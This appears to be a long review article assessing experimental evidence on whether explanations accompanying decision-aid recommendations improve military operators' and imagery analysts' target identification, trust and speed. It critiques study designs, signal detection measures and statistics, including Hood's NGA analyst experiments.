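# Do Explanations Help Military Operators and Intelligence Analysts Decide Under Time Pressure? The Experimental Evidence

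## What has been tested, and how can one tell whether an explanation helped?

Armed forces use software to help people identify what a sensor has picked up, such as a vehicle in an image or an aircraft on radar. Software that recommends an answer but leaves the decision to a person is a *decision aid*. An *explanation aid* is anything shown with the recommendation to convey why the software produced it or how far to rely on it. Defence laboratories and universities have tested whether explanations improve people's decisions by showing some participants only the recommendation and others an explanation as well.

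In March 2003, during the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire on an aircraft. They shot down a British Tornado jet, killing two airmen. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators concluded a failed transponder had led the Patriot system to misidentify the aircraft, and that they found no negligence by the crew. To test whether a different display would help with such a decision, researchers can simulate it, make the aid wrong on a known share of trials, and vary what the screen shows.

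The experiments use several kinds of task. In some, people identify military vehicles in sensor imagery, which may be electro-optical (EO, from an ordinary camera), infrared (IR, a record of heat) or synthetic aperture radar (SAR, a picture built from radar echoes). Untrained people find EO images the easiest to interpret and SAR images the hardest. In others, participants play an air-defence operator, a fighter pilot or a ship's officer, and classify aircraft or vessels from cues such as speed and course. Some experiments have participants act as infantry soldiers, with a device that signals whether the figure ahead is a friend. In others, people assign uninhabited vehicles to missions by choosing between plans that software has drawn up. This isn't identification, but participants must still decide whether to accept or overrule a recommendation, as in the other tasks.

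Most of this work belongs to human factors, the branch of applied psychology that studies people working with machines. Researchers in this field usually call explanation *transparency*, meaning how much of an aid's reasoning, evidence and expected outcomes its display shows. Explainable AI, as computer scientists use the term, developed largely separately. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran a programme of that name. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review written for the programme, describes its specific focus as deep networks and machine learning. This report does not cover the experiments run inside that programme, which are a separate subject. In many of the human-factors studies, the aid is closer to a script, and the experimenter chooses in advance which recommendations will be wrong. This makes the aid less like a modern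 classifier, but it also means that the experimenter knows exactly how reliable the aid is and can write reasons that fit each case.

### What a display can add to the answer

The additions differ widely, and the most common scheme for sorting them, known as SAT, comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed the scheme, which has three levels. Level 1 shows the aid's current state, goals and proposed action. Level 2 adds the reasoning behind the proposal and the constraints that went into it. Level 3 covers the predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those predictions.

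The table lists the forms of explanation that experimenters have tried, with an invented example of each. The scheme has no category for reference examples or second-best answers, so their placement is a judgement.

| Form | What the operator might see | SAT level |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | "This aid is right 80% of the time" | 3 |
| Confidence in this case | "Hostile, 65%" | 3 |
| Reasons in words | "Too fast for a fishing vessel" | 2 |
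| Underlying sensor evidence | The radar track or image region behind the answer | 2 |
| Reference examples | Stored pictures of the suggested vehicle beside the new one | nearest to 2 |
| Second-best answer | "If not a tank, then a self-propelled gun" | no clear place |
| Predicted outcome | "Will enter the shipping lane in 12 minutes" | 3 |

An aid's overall reliability figure is the same on every trial, so an operator can learn from it how often to follow the aid, but not on which trials. A confidence figure changes from case to case and could help the operator identify doubtful answers, but only if it is lower when the aid is wrong.

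Chen and colleagues modelled the SAT levels on the engineer Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, then comprehends them, then projects what comes next. Unlike Endsley's levels, the SAT levels need not build on each other. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may manage with only the proposed action and the predicted outcome, without the reasoning.

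Experimenters have still mostly made each level include the ones below it. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017) reports a ship-identification experiment in which level 1 showed coloured threat indicators, level 2 added a written reason for each, and level 3 added written predictions. This kind of design can't test predictions without reasons, the combination that Chen and colleagues thought might suit a hurried operator. Each higher level also puts more text on the screen.

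### Why the aid alone is the right baseline

A full experiment has three conditions: no aid, the aid's answer alone, and the answer with an explanation. According to Chan, Tove Helldin's 2014 experiment on target classification used these three.

Suppose people identify 65% of contacts correctly without help, 80% when they see a decision aid's answer, and 81% when they also see its reasons. Someone who compared 81% with 65% would attribute 16 percentage points to the explanation, although 15 of them come from the answer. The explanation's effect can be measured only by comparing the aid alone with the aid plus an explanation. The aid's reliability and the difficulty of the contacts must be the same in both conditions.

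The no-aid condition tests whether the aid is worth having at all. Chan set the aid's reliability at 70% because Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon had found in 2007 that people using automation less reliable than that did worse than people with none. An experiment without a no-aid condition, such as Chan's, can show whether adding reasons to a recommendation helps, but not whether operators would have done better without the aid.

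Even the aid-alone baseline can include some explanation. Chan's level 1 gave an answer along with coloured indicators that showed which of a ship's attributes looked threatening. A baseline like this makes the remaining explanation look less useful than it is.

Researchers can run these conditions *within participants*, so that each person works under all of them, or *between participants*, with a different group for each. A within-participants design works better with few people because it compares each person with themselves, so differences in skill between people don't affect the comparison. Its weakness is that earlier conditions can affect later ones, which is called carry-over. People improve with practice and get tired, and someone who has seen the aid's reasons for twenty minutes may keep using what they learned after the reasons disappear. Varying the order of conditions across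 people spreads practice and fatigue evenly, but it can't undo learning that carries over from one condition to another and not the reverse. A between-participants design avoids carry-over but needs many more people to detect the same effect, which is a serious problem when the participants are serving pilots or analysts.

### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Accuracy, the share of contacts a person identifies correctly, is easy to misread as a measure of success because it combines decisions made when the aid is right with those made when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues separate the possible outcomes and match them to the terms of signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements.

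| Aid's advice | What the operator does | Outcome | Signal-detection term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | Correct acceptance | Hit |
| Right | Overrules it | Disuse | Miss |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Misuse | False alarm |
| Wrong | Overrules it and answers correctly | Correct rejection | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Overrules it and gives another wrong answer | Error | None |

The terms *misuse* and *disuse* come from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is neglect of it, which they commonly traced to false alarms. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) describes both as frequent. *Reliance* is the neutral term for what people do with advice, whether or not they follow it.

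The table labels outcomes, and a bad outcome does not necessarily mean the operator followed a bad policy. If an aid is right 90% of the time and the operator cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, accepting every answer is the best available strategy, but one answer in ten will still count as misuse.

The harder problem is that an explanation can change acceptance in two ways. It may make people better at telling right advice from wrong, or it may just make them more willing to say yes. More acceptance of right advice is consistent with either. Signal detection theory separates the two with a pair of measures, for which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas. Let H be the rate at which a person accepts right advice and F the rate at which they accept wrong advice. Then

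d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle (so z(0.5) is 0). The picture behind the formulas is that every recommendation strikes the operator as more or less plausible, and the operator accepts those above some threshold. *Sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the average plausibility of right advice and that of wrong advice. At zero the operator can't tell them apart. *Response bias*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the neutral point. A negative c means a leaning towards acceptance, a positive one a leaning towards rejection.

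A hypothetical operator who accepts 90% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice has d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.30) ≈ 1.81 and c ≈ −0.38.

Now suppose that with an explanation on the screen the same operator accepts 95% of right advice and 44% of wrong advice. Sensitivity is practically unchanged, at 1.80. Bias has moved to −0.75. The operator has become more agreeable and no more discerning. Yet if the aid is right 90% of the time, and there are only two possible identities, overall accuracy goes up from 88% to 91%, and a researcher who looked at nothing else would report that the explanation worked. With an aid that is right 60% of the time, the identical change in behaviour would lower accuracy from 82% to 79%. (Blind acceptance of the better aid would have scored 90%, which beats the operator's own performance before the explanation.)

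So d′ is the figure to look for when a study reports it, though it has weaknesses. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that it is free of bias only if the plausibility of right and wrong advice follows normal curves with the same spread, which accept-or-reject data cannot confirm. The fifth row of the table, where the operator rejects wrong advice and then picks a different wrong answer, also does not fit neatly into a two-way scheme.

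Small numbers of trials distort d′ more than either of these problems. Wrong recommendations are usually the minority, and Chan's participants saw six in each condition. If someone accepts none of the six, F is 0 and z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of trials, so none out of six becomes 0.5 out of 7. If that person instead accepts one wrong recommendation, F becomes 1.5 out of 7 and d′ drops by about 0.67, more than a third of the invented operator's score. Only averaging over many people reduces this effect.

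### Trust, time and workload

Trust and reliance often diverge. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is behaviour, so a person may trust an aid and still not use it, for example because there is no time to engage it.

*Trust calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the aid can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the aid's capability overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of it distrust, which leads to disuse. They also define *resolution* as how finely trust tracks differences in capability. An operator who regards every answer from a 70%-reliable aid as 70% likely to be right is well calibrated on average but has no resolution between cases. Telling operators the aid's overall reliability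 could produce this kind of trust, but resolution between cases requires information that differs from one case to the next.

Higher trust is not in itself a good result. Chen and colleagues say they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because an operator who learns more about an unreliable aid should trust it less. Yet studies often list increased trust as a benefit of explanation.

Trust is usually measured with a questionnaire that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) describes how they built it for the US Air Force. Seven students of linguistics or English sorted words by their connection to trust, 120 people rated the 96 words that remained, and another group compared a shorter list in pairs. The researchers used the resulting clusters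 to write twelve statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", which people rate from 1 to 7. Ratings of trust and distrust were so negatively correlated that the researchers treated them as two ends of one scale. They also recommended validating the questionnaire by checking whether ratings and reliance fall together when a system gets worse.

Later studies cast doubt on treating the questionnaire as a single scale. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) gave it to 1,485 people online and found that it fitted acceptably only with trust and distrust as separate factors. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, reached the same conclusion from 503 completed questionnaires in six US Army experiments, all of which involved identifying targets with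 an autonomous agent. An explanation might reduce distrust without increasing trust, and a combined score would obscure the difference. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* also provides evidence that the original form skews answers towards trust. A constant skew matters little when comparing two displays within one experiment, but it means that a score of 5 out of 7 does not prove that operators trust an aid.

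*Decision time* is easier to measure, and the main difficulty is deciding which times to average together. Chan timed each contact from when the participant selected it to when they submitted an identity, and sorted the times by outcome. A few extra seconds may be worthwhile if the participant uses them to overrule a wrong answer, but are wasted if the participant only confirms a right one. A single average doesn't show which of these an explanation has caused.

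*Workload* is the mental effort a task demands, and researchers nearly always measure it by asking people to rate it. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* describes how Hart and Staveland derived the standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), from ratings collected in 16 experiments. Respondents rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. NASA describes the overall score as a weighted average of these six ratings, though some researchers, including Chan, weight them equally.

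Explanations could raise or lower workload. Chen and colleagues expect more information to take more effort to read, partly offset where the display does a calculation that operators would otherwise do in their heads. The workload index can miss such an effect because people commonly fill it in once, at the end of a block of trials. If an explanation added no effort on fourteen easy contacts but a lot on six hard ones, the index would show only a single, unremarkable score.

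## Do reference images and confidence figures help people identify vehicles in sensor imagery?

Imagery analysts often compare a new image with stored pictures of known vehicles. In *Imagery Analyst Workstation User-Interface Analysis and User-Interface Requirements Document*, Malek, Brett and colleagues (1999) gave working US Air Force analysts a realistic exercise with 11 SAR images from a fictional mission and 11 accompanying reference images. Software that suggests a vehicle's identity can spare the analyst some searching by also supplying the reference images.

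Holly Zelnio and Mary Fendley tested reference images, along with confidence figures and second-best answers, in an experiment at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and Wright State University. Thirty people from a college community looked at EO, IR and SAR images and decided whether each one showed one of three types of vehicle or no target. They worked with five displays:

- no aid
- one answer with a confidence figure
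- one answer with a confidence figure and reference images
- two answers, each with a confidence figure
- two answers with reference images

Without the aid, participants identified 63.7% of the images correctly. With it, they identified between 80.7% and 86.5%, depending on the display. Every version of the aid therefore improved accuracy by at least 17 percentage points, and the best and worst versions differed by less than 6. The novices had the most room to improve on SAR images, where they scored 45.6% unaided. Guessing among the four possible answers would have scored about 25%.

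Participants reported the most confidence in their decisions, and the most trust in the aid, when it showed one answer with reference images. They were no more accurate with that display than with the other aided ones. Participants also saw a single answer without reference images, so the experiment can show what the images contributed. Every aided display included a confidence figure, so the figure's effect can't be separated from that of the answer itself.

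The aid also slowed participants down, from 4.92 seconds per image unaided to 8.72 seconds with the fullest display, which combined two answers with reference images. That would add about an hour over a thousand images. *Human performance modelling for image analyst decision support design* (Zelnio and Fendley, 2018) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment by the same researchers. An aid for classifying EO and SAR images raised accuracy and confidence but did not save time. People trusted that aid more on EO images, although their aided decisions were more accurate on SAR images. Perhaps they trusted it more on EO images because they could check its answers themselves.

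These figures don't show whether person and aid together did better than the aid would have done alone, because that comparison requires the aid's own accuracy on the same images. Participants improved on the aid if it was right 80% of the time, but made its answers worse by overruling them if it was right 95% of the time. The overall percentages also don't show whether reference images helped anyone reject bad advice.

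### Confirmation and anchoring

Two biases could explain why people felt surer without being more accurate. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence that fits an answer one already favours and overlook evidence against it. *Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one meets. Reference images could encourage both. A participant who reads "tank" and then sees only pictures of tanks can look for similarities but has no other vehicle to compare them with. Adding a second possible answer with its own pictures at least allows that comparison.

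Zelnio and Fendley examined participants' biases and mental shortcuts, and found that people used the aid differently depending on how closely the sensor's images resemble what the eye sees. A plausible explanation is that most people can form their own view of an EO image before they consider the suggestion, so the main risk is that they use the aid to confirm that view. With a SAR image, an untrained person often has no initial view and anchors on the suggestion. If so, asking people to commit to an answer before they see the aid's would help more with EO images than with SAR images, where their first answers would be wrong more than half the time. Eye tracking could help test this explanation because it records whether people look first at the image or at the suggestion. Zelnio, Frame and Fendley (2020) applied the method to aids of this kind in *Using Eye Tracking to Evaluate Decision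 Support Systems of Imagery Classification*.

Offering a second possible answer can also do harm. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) describes the evidence, a 1996 experiment by Entin, Entin and Serfaty, in its review of earlier work. Participants searched distorted scenes of seven to ten black silhouettes, about half of them targets. An aid marked the objects it classified as targets, and participants could call up more information about each one. One version of the aid showed the closest matching target, another added a confidence rating to that match, and a third showed the three closest matches in order.

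All versions of the aid detected 90% of the targets. People performed best with the three ranked matches when the aid's false-alarm rate was 10%, but worst with them when it was 40%, probably because three candidate identities give a person three chances to see a resemblance in an object that isn't a target. Afterwards, most participants said they would prefer the closest match with a confidence rating under high time pressure. The review does not report how many people took part.

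### Cue boxes with nothing to explain them

See and colleagues' own experiment tested an aid that marked possible targets without identifying them or giving reasons or confidence figures. Participants looked for a Scud missile launcher in SAR images from an F-15 fighter's radar. Every image contained the launcher, a truck of similar shape and a communications van. In half of the trials, four white boxes marked places where an algorithm had detected something. The 12 participants were volunteers from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. None had used radar operationally, though nine had taken part in earlier experiments with SAR images. Each saw the same 180 images with and without boxes.

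On average, the boxes made no difference to accuracy or speed. Participants found the launcher in 79% of images either way, and took 5.4 seconds without boxes and 5.5 seconds with them. Only their confidence changed, rising from 4.1 to 4.4 on a six-point scale. The reference images had also raised confidence without improving decisions.

The results behind the average varied widely depending on where the boxes were. The table shows the percentage of images in which participants found the launcher.

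| Boxes | Open ground | Along a tree line | Among scattered trees | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None shown | 95 | 80 | 63 | 79 |
| On none of the vehicles | 100 | 61 | 51 | 71 |
| On the launcher and the truck | 95 | 91 | 53 | 80 |
| On all three vehicles | 86 | 96 | 82 | 88 |

See and colleagues conclude that when every box was a false alarm, people did worse than with no aid. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the first row averages all 180 images, while each of the other rows covers a different 60. Images in which the algorithm missed every vehicle may also be harder for people. Participants had seen those same 60 images without boxes, and their scores on them would have been the proper baseline. The conclusion also doesn't fit the result on open ground, where people found the launcher every time despite four false boxes. They may have been able to ignore the false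 boxes when the launcher was easy to see.

At least three of the four boxes did not mark the launcher. In a 1986 experiment by Jauer and colleagues, which the same review describes, people designated 67% of targets correctly both without an aid and with one that produced three false alarms per image. They designated 90% correctly when the aid produced only one false alarm per image. The algorithm in the Scud experiment scored each place it marked, and the researchers used those scores to choose the top four. But they drew all four boxes alike, so participants could not see which detection was strongest.

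### Shading the image by confidence

Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, tested a display that tinted the image red in proportion to a classifier's confidence at each point (soft highlighting), instead of drawing boxes around likely targets (hard highlighting). Strong detections stand out and weak ones leave a faint tint, with no cut-off that removes possible targets from the display.

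They first checked that the gradation itself matters. In one experiment, 41 people recruited online searched grids of 100 handwritten digits for every "2", helped by a simulated classifier of low accuracy. In the soft version, each digit's darkness followed the classifier's confidence. The hard version looked the same except that it used only two shades, dark for digits above 50% confidence and pale for the rest. People found targets faster with the soft version. The effect sizes ranged from 0.22 to 0.53 in Cohen's *d*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

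Three further experiments used satellite photographs and a real neural network. The participants, again online and untrained, looked for McDonald's restaurants, which stood in for the buildings and sites an analyst might look for. In the first experiment, 84 people clicked until they found the restaurant. In the second, 90 people could also say there was none. In the third, another 90 gave a single answer per image and learned only afterwards whether it was right.

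| Measure | No highlighting | Boxes | Graded shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong clicks per image (first experiment) | 7.6 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Targets found (second) | 43.9% | 62.8% | 70.7% |
| Seconds spent on images with no target (second) | 9.4 | 9.6 | 11.3 |
| Targets found (third) | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| Sensitivity, d′ (third) | 2.07 | 2.45 | 2.60 |

Here d′ measures how well people told targets from background, rather than right advice from wrong. Both kinds of highlighting improved d′ by more than a standard deviation (*d* = 1.27 for shading and 1.03 for boxes). Shading's advantage over boxes was much smaller, at 0.36, and fell just short of statistical significance. That advantage was clearer in the first two experiments, where a buzzer sounded as soon as people clicked in the wrong place. The third experiment had no buzzer, so it is the better guide to the work of real analysts, who don't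 get one.

Even when the classifier gave a target less than 50% confidence, people in the second experiment were more likely to find it with shading than with boxes or no highlighting. Boxes don't mark such targets, but shading may still show them faintly. However, people with shading spent longer on images with no target, and in the third experiment both forms of highlighting led people to report more restaurants that weren't there.

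Kneusel and Mozer also tested the classifier alone and found that people with shading outperformed both it and people without highlighting. Pooled across participants, d′ was 2.70 for people with shading, 1.90 for people without highlighting, and 1.97 or 2.19 for the classifier, depending on where the researchers set its threshold. Shading carries more information than boxes do, which may fully explain its advantage over them.

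### When graded confidence made people worse

An experiment on subway security gives a reason for caution. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had graduate students at Tsinghua University look for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-ray images of baggage, with nine seconds per image. They used two versions of an automated aid. One labelled every bag "Danger" or "Safe", and the other also used "Warning" and "Possible safe" for lower-confidence judgements. Each student used both versions at a single reliability level of 70%, 80% or 90%, and knew the figure in advance. The analysis covers 18 students, six at each level.

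When the aid was 70% or 80% reliable, students' sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two-label and four-label versions. At 90% reliability, they did clearly better with two labels, exceeding the aid alone by about 11%. With four labels, their average sensitivity (d′) was 1.87, below the 2.56 the aid would have scored alone.

The extra labels were informative, because the aid in the 90% condition was set so that "Danger" would be right in 24 of 27 cases and "Warning" in only 3 of 7. Students should have gained by accepting "Danger" and checking "Warning" carefully. Zhou suggests that following the advice of such an accurate aid was enough, and that the lower-confidence labels added confusion and more chances to go wrong. Those labels may have prompted students to overrule correct advice.

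Six people per group is very few, and Zhou excluded one student for scoring below the aid, which biases any comparison between people and aid in the people's favour. Zhou recommends graded alarms for less reliable aids, but the evidence for this is weak. Students at 70% reliability rated the graded version more competent and reliable, but those differences weren't significant either. The study had no unaided condition, though Zhou puts the students' unaided d′ at roughly 2. If that is right, students with the 70%-reliable aid and two labels, who reached about 1.8, might have done as well without it.

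Zhou's result and Kneusel and Mozer's are compatible. Kneusel and Mozer's shading was on the image itself and showed people where to look, which is the hard part of searching a large scene. Zhou's labels appeared at the bottom of the screen. In both versions of Zhou's aid, a red rectangle marked any item the aid had detected, so the students already knew where to look and the labels only gave them another judgement to weigh.

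### Similar examples and heatmaps

Modern image classifiers can produce two kinds of visual explanation automatically. One shows earlier images that resemble the image being classified, much like Zelnio and Fendley's reference images. The other is a *saliency map*, or heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the answer.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity*, compared the two in an online simulation of airport baggage screening with 280 participants. The aid first gave a run of correct answers, so that participants came to trust it, and then several wrong ones in a row. The errors were false alarms for some participants and missed threats for others. The researchers chose bags in which an untrained person could spot the error with some effort. They also varied whether explanations appeared for every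 bag, only for difficult ones, or only on request.

Whether people saw similar examples or heatmaps significantly affected how far they went along with the aid while it was wrong, which is when an explanation matters most. The type of error affected how they treated the aid's later advice, and how often they asked for an explanation or for the true answer. The timing of the explanations affected how much trust people reported. Because the comparison was between two forms of explanation, it doesn't show whether either is better than the aid's answer alone.

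*Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching* (Wazzan, Wright and colleagues, 2025) compared the software's answer alone with the same answer plus a visual explanation. The task came from TraffickCam, a search engine that helps investigators of human trafficking identify the hotel room in a photograph. The software returns a ranked list of similar rooms, and the user decides which, if any, come from the same hotel. Half of the participants could also open a heatmap showing which parts of two pictures the software had found alike. Each person identified four hotels, with no time limit. The heatmaps had no significant effect on accuracy or confidence.

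One of the researchers' examples suggests why. For a pair of rooms from different hotels, the heatmap highlighted the scarves across the beds. The scarves looked similar at a glance but had different stripes, and the lamps elsewhere in the pictures differed too. The heatmap correctly showed where the software had found a resemblance, but the user still had to compare the two pictures to learn that the resemblance was superficial, just as they would have without the heatmap.

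But the null result is weak evidence. The researchers recruited 54 people on a college campus and analysed 45 of them, 26 without heatmaps and 19 with. By the standard formula, a simple comparison of groups that size would reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, which is more than twice the advantage of shading over boxes in the third satellite experiment. Seven of the nine people excluded had access to heatmaps but never opened one. Without them, the two groups are no longer a fair random split, because people who choose to open a heatmap may differ from people who don't.

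Those seven, about a quarter of everyone who had the feature, did not click on it even though the task was difficult and had no time limit. Participants who understood image search well were more accurate than the others and used the heatmaps less, mostly to verify a match they had already found. Within this group, those who had access to heatmaps were significantly less confident than those who had none, whereas reference images raised confidence in the vehicle experiment.

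## Do professional imagery analysts make fewer errors when they can inspect the aid's workings?

In *The Devil You Don't Know*, Hood (2023) recruited professional imagery analysts, whereas Zelnio and Fendley's participants were novices at reading imagery. Hood worked at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces intelligence from satellite and aerial images for the US government, and designed the experiments during a research fellowship in 2020–21.

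In the first experiment, analysts counted the four-door sedans in four satellite images. The images were blurry and included other cars, such as two-door sedans and hatchbacks, that were easy to mistake for the target. Two geospatial analysts had determined the correct answers in advance, agreeing 92% of the time and resolving their disagreements by discussion. Of the 75 analysts with imagery backgrounds who signed up, 47 finished, and these had about eight years' experience on average. They were unpaid and worked at their own pace, taking 10 to 20 minutes.

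Each image came with advice from a decision aid that, according to the instructions, ran six algorithms. Thirty-seven of the analysts saw only the aid's count of the sedans. The other 38 saw a table of six statistical models, with each model's estimate and two scores, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC). These scores measure how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. Lower scores are better, so analysts had to find the model that was lowest on both and read off its estimate. In the example Hood prints, that model is model 2, which estimates 4 sedans. The other five estimates range from 6 to 26.

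Analysts with the table were off by 3.94 cars on average, and those with the single number by 6.06 (p = 0.03). No group worked without advice. Hood doesn't give the true counts, so it is unclear whether an error of four cars is large.

Hood's reported test result implies a Cohen's *d* of about 0.68, a respectable effect but a very uncertain one, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 1.3. Hood instead reports a *d* of 3.35, which would mean that almost everyone with the table did better than almost everyone without it. That figure comes from dividing the difference between the two averages by their standard errors, when the formula calls for the standard deviation among people.

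### Invented workings

Hood drew each recommendation at random from a range centred on the right answer, rather than using an algorithm to analyse the images. The advice was correct on average, but any single number could be far off. The table was also invented, so it didn't show where the advice really came from. Nor did it mark which cars the aid had supposedly counted, so analysts couldn't use it to check the count against the image.

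An analyst who knew the statistics might even have spotted the invention. The first criterion is defined as

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of parameters in the model and L is the likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits. Because 2k is positive, the AIC can't be smaller than −2 ln L. In the printed example, the winning model has an AIC of 3,122 and a −2 ln L of 3,824. The table also includes a version of the AIC corrected for small samples, and by that score the best model is number 6, which puts the number of sedans at 24.

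Hood used random advice to measure accuracy and reliance separately. Error was how far a participant's answer was from the right answer, and "actual reliance" was how far it was from the aid's number, with a smaller distance meaning more reliance. But the aid's numbers were centred on the right answer, so anyone who counts well will also be close to the aid's number. Suppose an image contains 20 sedans and the aid's number falls anywhere between 14 and 26. If two analysts ignore the aid, and one counts 20 while the other counts 26, they will be 3 and 6 away from its number on average, so the first will seem twice as reliant as the second.

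The analysts' answers differed from the aid's number by 5.01 with the table and 6.01 without it, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.26). Hood concludes that the table did not change how much people relied on the aid. The measure can't support that conclusion, because it also depends on how well people count.

### Why the errors might have fallen

If the table held no real information about the advice, something else must explain the result. The simplest possibility is that comparing six models made people concentrate, and they may then have counted more carefully. Hood similarly attributes the better scores in the second experiment to people working harder. The time people took would be useful evidence. Hood recorded it in both experiments, but none of the monograph's 18 appendices reports it, and there is no figure for how long analysts spent with the table. The only statement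 about time is a remark in the recommendations that people who could choose their format were more accurate without spending more time.

Distrust could also have cut errors. An analyst who sees six models produce estimates from 4 to 26 may decide to ignore the aid and count again. In that case the table would have helped by showing how uncertain the estimates were, though it wasn't designed to. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, offers some support for the idea that distrust leads to checking. People who trusted the AI less made more use of the underlying evidence, and one participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlation was modest (r = −0.29), with trust accounting for about 8% of the variation in evidence use, and it doesn't show that lowering someone's trust would make them check more.

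Perhaps the table instead impressed people, and they used the advice more. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, cites a finding that meaningless numbers presented as an explanation led both AI experts and non-experts to trust a system too much. In most settings that would do harm, but Hood's random numbers were centred on the truth, so relying on them could help. If the analyst who counted 26 sedans when there were 20 split the difference with the aid, they would be off by 3 on average instead of 6. Analysts with the table did give answers slightly closer to the aid's numbers, which fits this explanation, but better counting would have produced the same pattern.

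The mere presence of an explanation seems less likely to have improved performance. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested *placebic* explanations, which have no useful content, on 189 people recruited online. Participants had to work out the best age for various imaginary people to claim their US state pension. After each of ten practice cases, one group saw only the right answer, another also saw an empty explanation ("Filing at 70 produces the most benefits"), and a third saw the answer with a real explanation, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. All three groups then did ten more cases without explanations. The average error was 2.87 years for the group that had seen no explanations, 3.05 for the group that had seen empty ones and 2.52 for the group that had seen real ones. The first two results were statistically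 equivalent, to within half a year. People were still as satisfied with the software when its explanations were empty as when they were real.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers had a similar result. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught online workers two chess tactics with a program that recommended moves. Its empty explanations were statements like "This move is the most advantageous", while its real ones named the tactic, such as a pawn attacking the king and a rook at once. People who had seen the real explanations did better on the test puzzles.

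Both experiments measured what people had learned after the explanations were removed, whereas Hood's analysts had the table in front of them while counting. The table was also false rather than empty, and Shymanski and colleagues treat false explanations as a separate category. So their results don't rule out an effect of effort or distrust. A third group with a genuine table would have shown whether the content mattered.

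The result could also be due to chance. Hood tested eight hypotheses across the two experiments and chose the statistical models by how well they fitted the data, so a p-value of 0.03 from 47 people is not strong evidence. Chance is less likely, though, because the table group also made fewer errors in the second experiment.

Dropout may also have skewed the comparison. Twelve of the 37 analysts given the single number quit, as did 16 of the 38 given the table. The difference in rates isn't significant, but the two groups could still have lost different kinds of people. The dense statistical table may have driven away impatient analysts who would also have counted carelessly, leaving more careful ones in that group.

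Dropout alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the groups, but it could explain why the gap was statistically significant. If the people who quit the single-number group would have done as well as those who finished, that whole group would have been off by 6.06 on average. The table would then have had no effect only if the 16 people who quit the table group would have been off by about 9 on average, more than twice as much as those who stayed. But if those 16 had been off by just 4.6, the gap would no longer have been statistically significant, assuming the same standard error.

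### Letting people choose the format

For the second experiment, Hood recruited 124 current and former business analysts and editors from NGA, who counted spelling and grammar errors in four texts. Everyone saw both formats during the instructions. Half could then choose between them, and Hood assigned a format to the rest. Most choosers, 68.1%, took the single number. (That percentage doesn't match a whole number of people out of either the 62 who could choose or the 55 of them who finished, but it can't be far off.)

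The table shows how far people's counts were from the right answer on average, according to the appendix.

| | Single number | Table of models |
|---|---|---|
| Hood assigned the format | 4.83 | 3.04 |
| Participant chose the format | 3.35 | 3.46 |

People who had to use the single number did worst, and the other three groups performed similarly. Hood infers that offering a choice may matter more for accuracy than adding explanation.

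The dropout rates make this hard to accept. Of the 62 people given a choice, 55 finished (88.7%), compared with 28 of the 62 people without one (45.2%). Hood treats completion as a measure of engagement and counts the gap as a benefit of choice. But the gap could equally have arisen because withholding the choice put people off, since they had just learned about a format that they might have preferred and couldn't have. In the first experiment, where nobody knew of an alternative, 63% finished, though the people and the task were different.

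Whatever caused the gap, the accuracy scores cover nearly everyone who had a choice but fewer than half of those who didn't. If careless people were more likely to quit, those who finished without a choice were unusually careful, and choice helped more than the scores suggest. It helped less than they suggest if the people who quit were skilled but had too much other work. Hood doesn't report how accurate people were before they quit, which would have helped indicate who was leaving.

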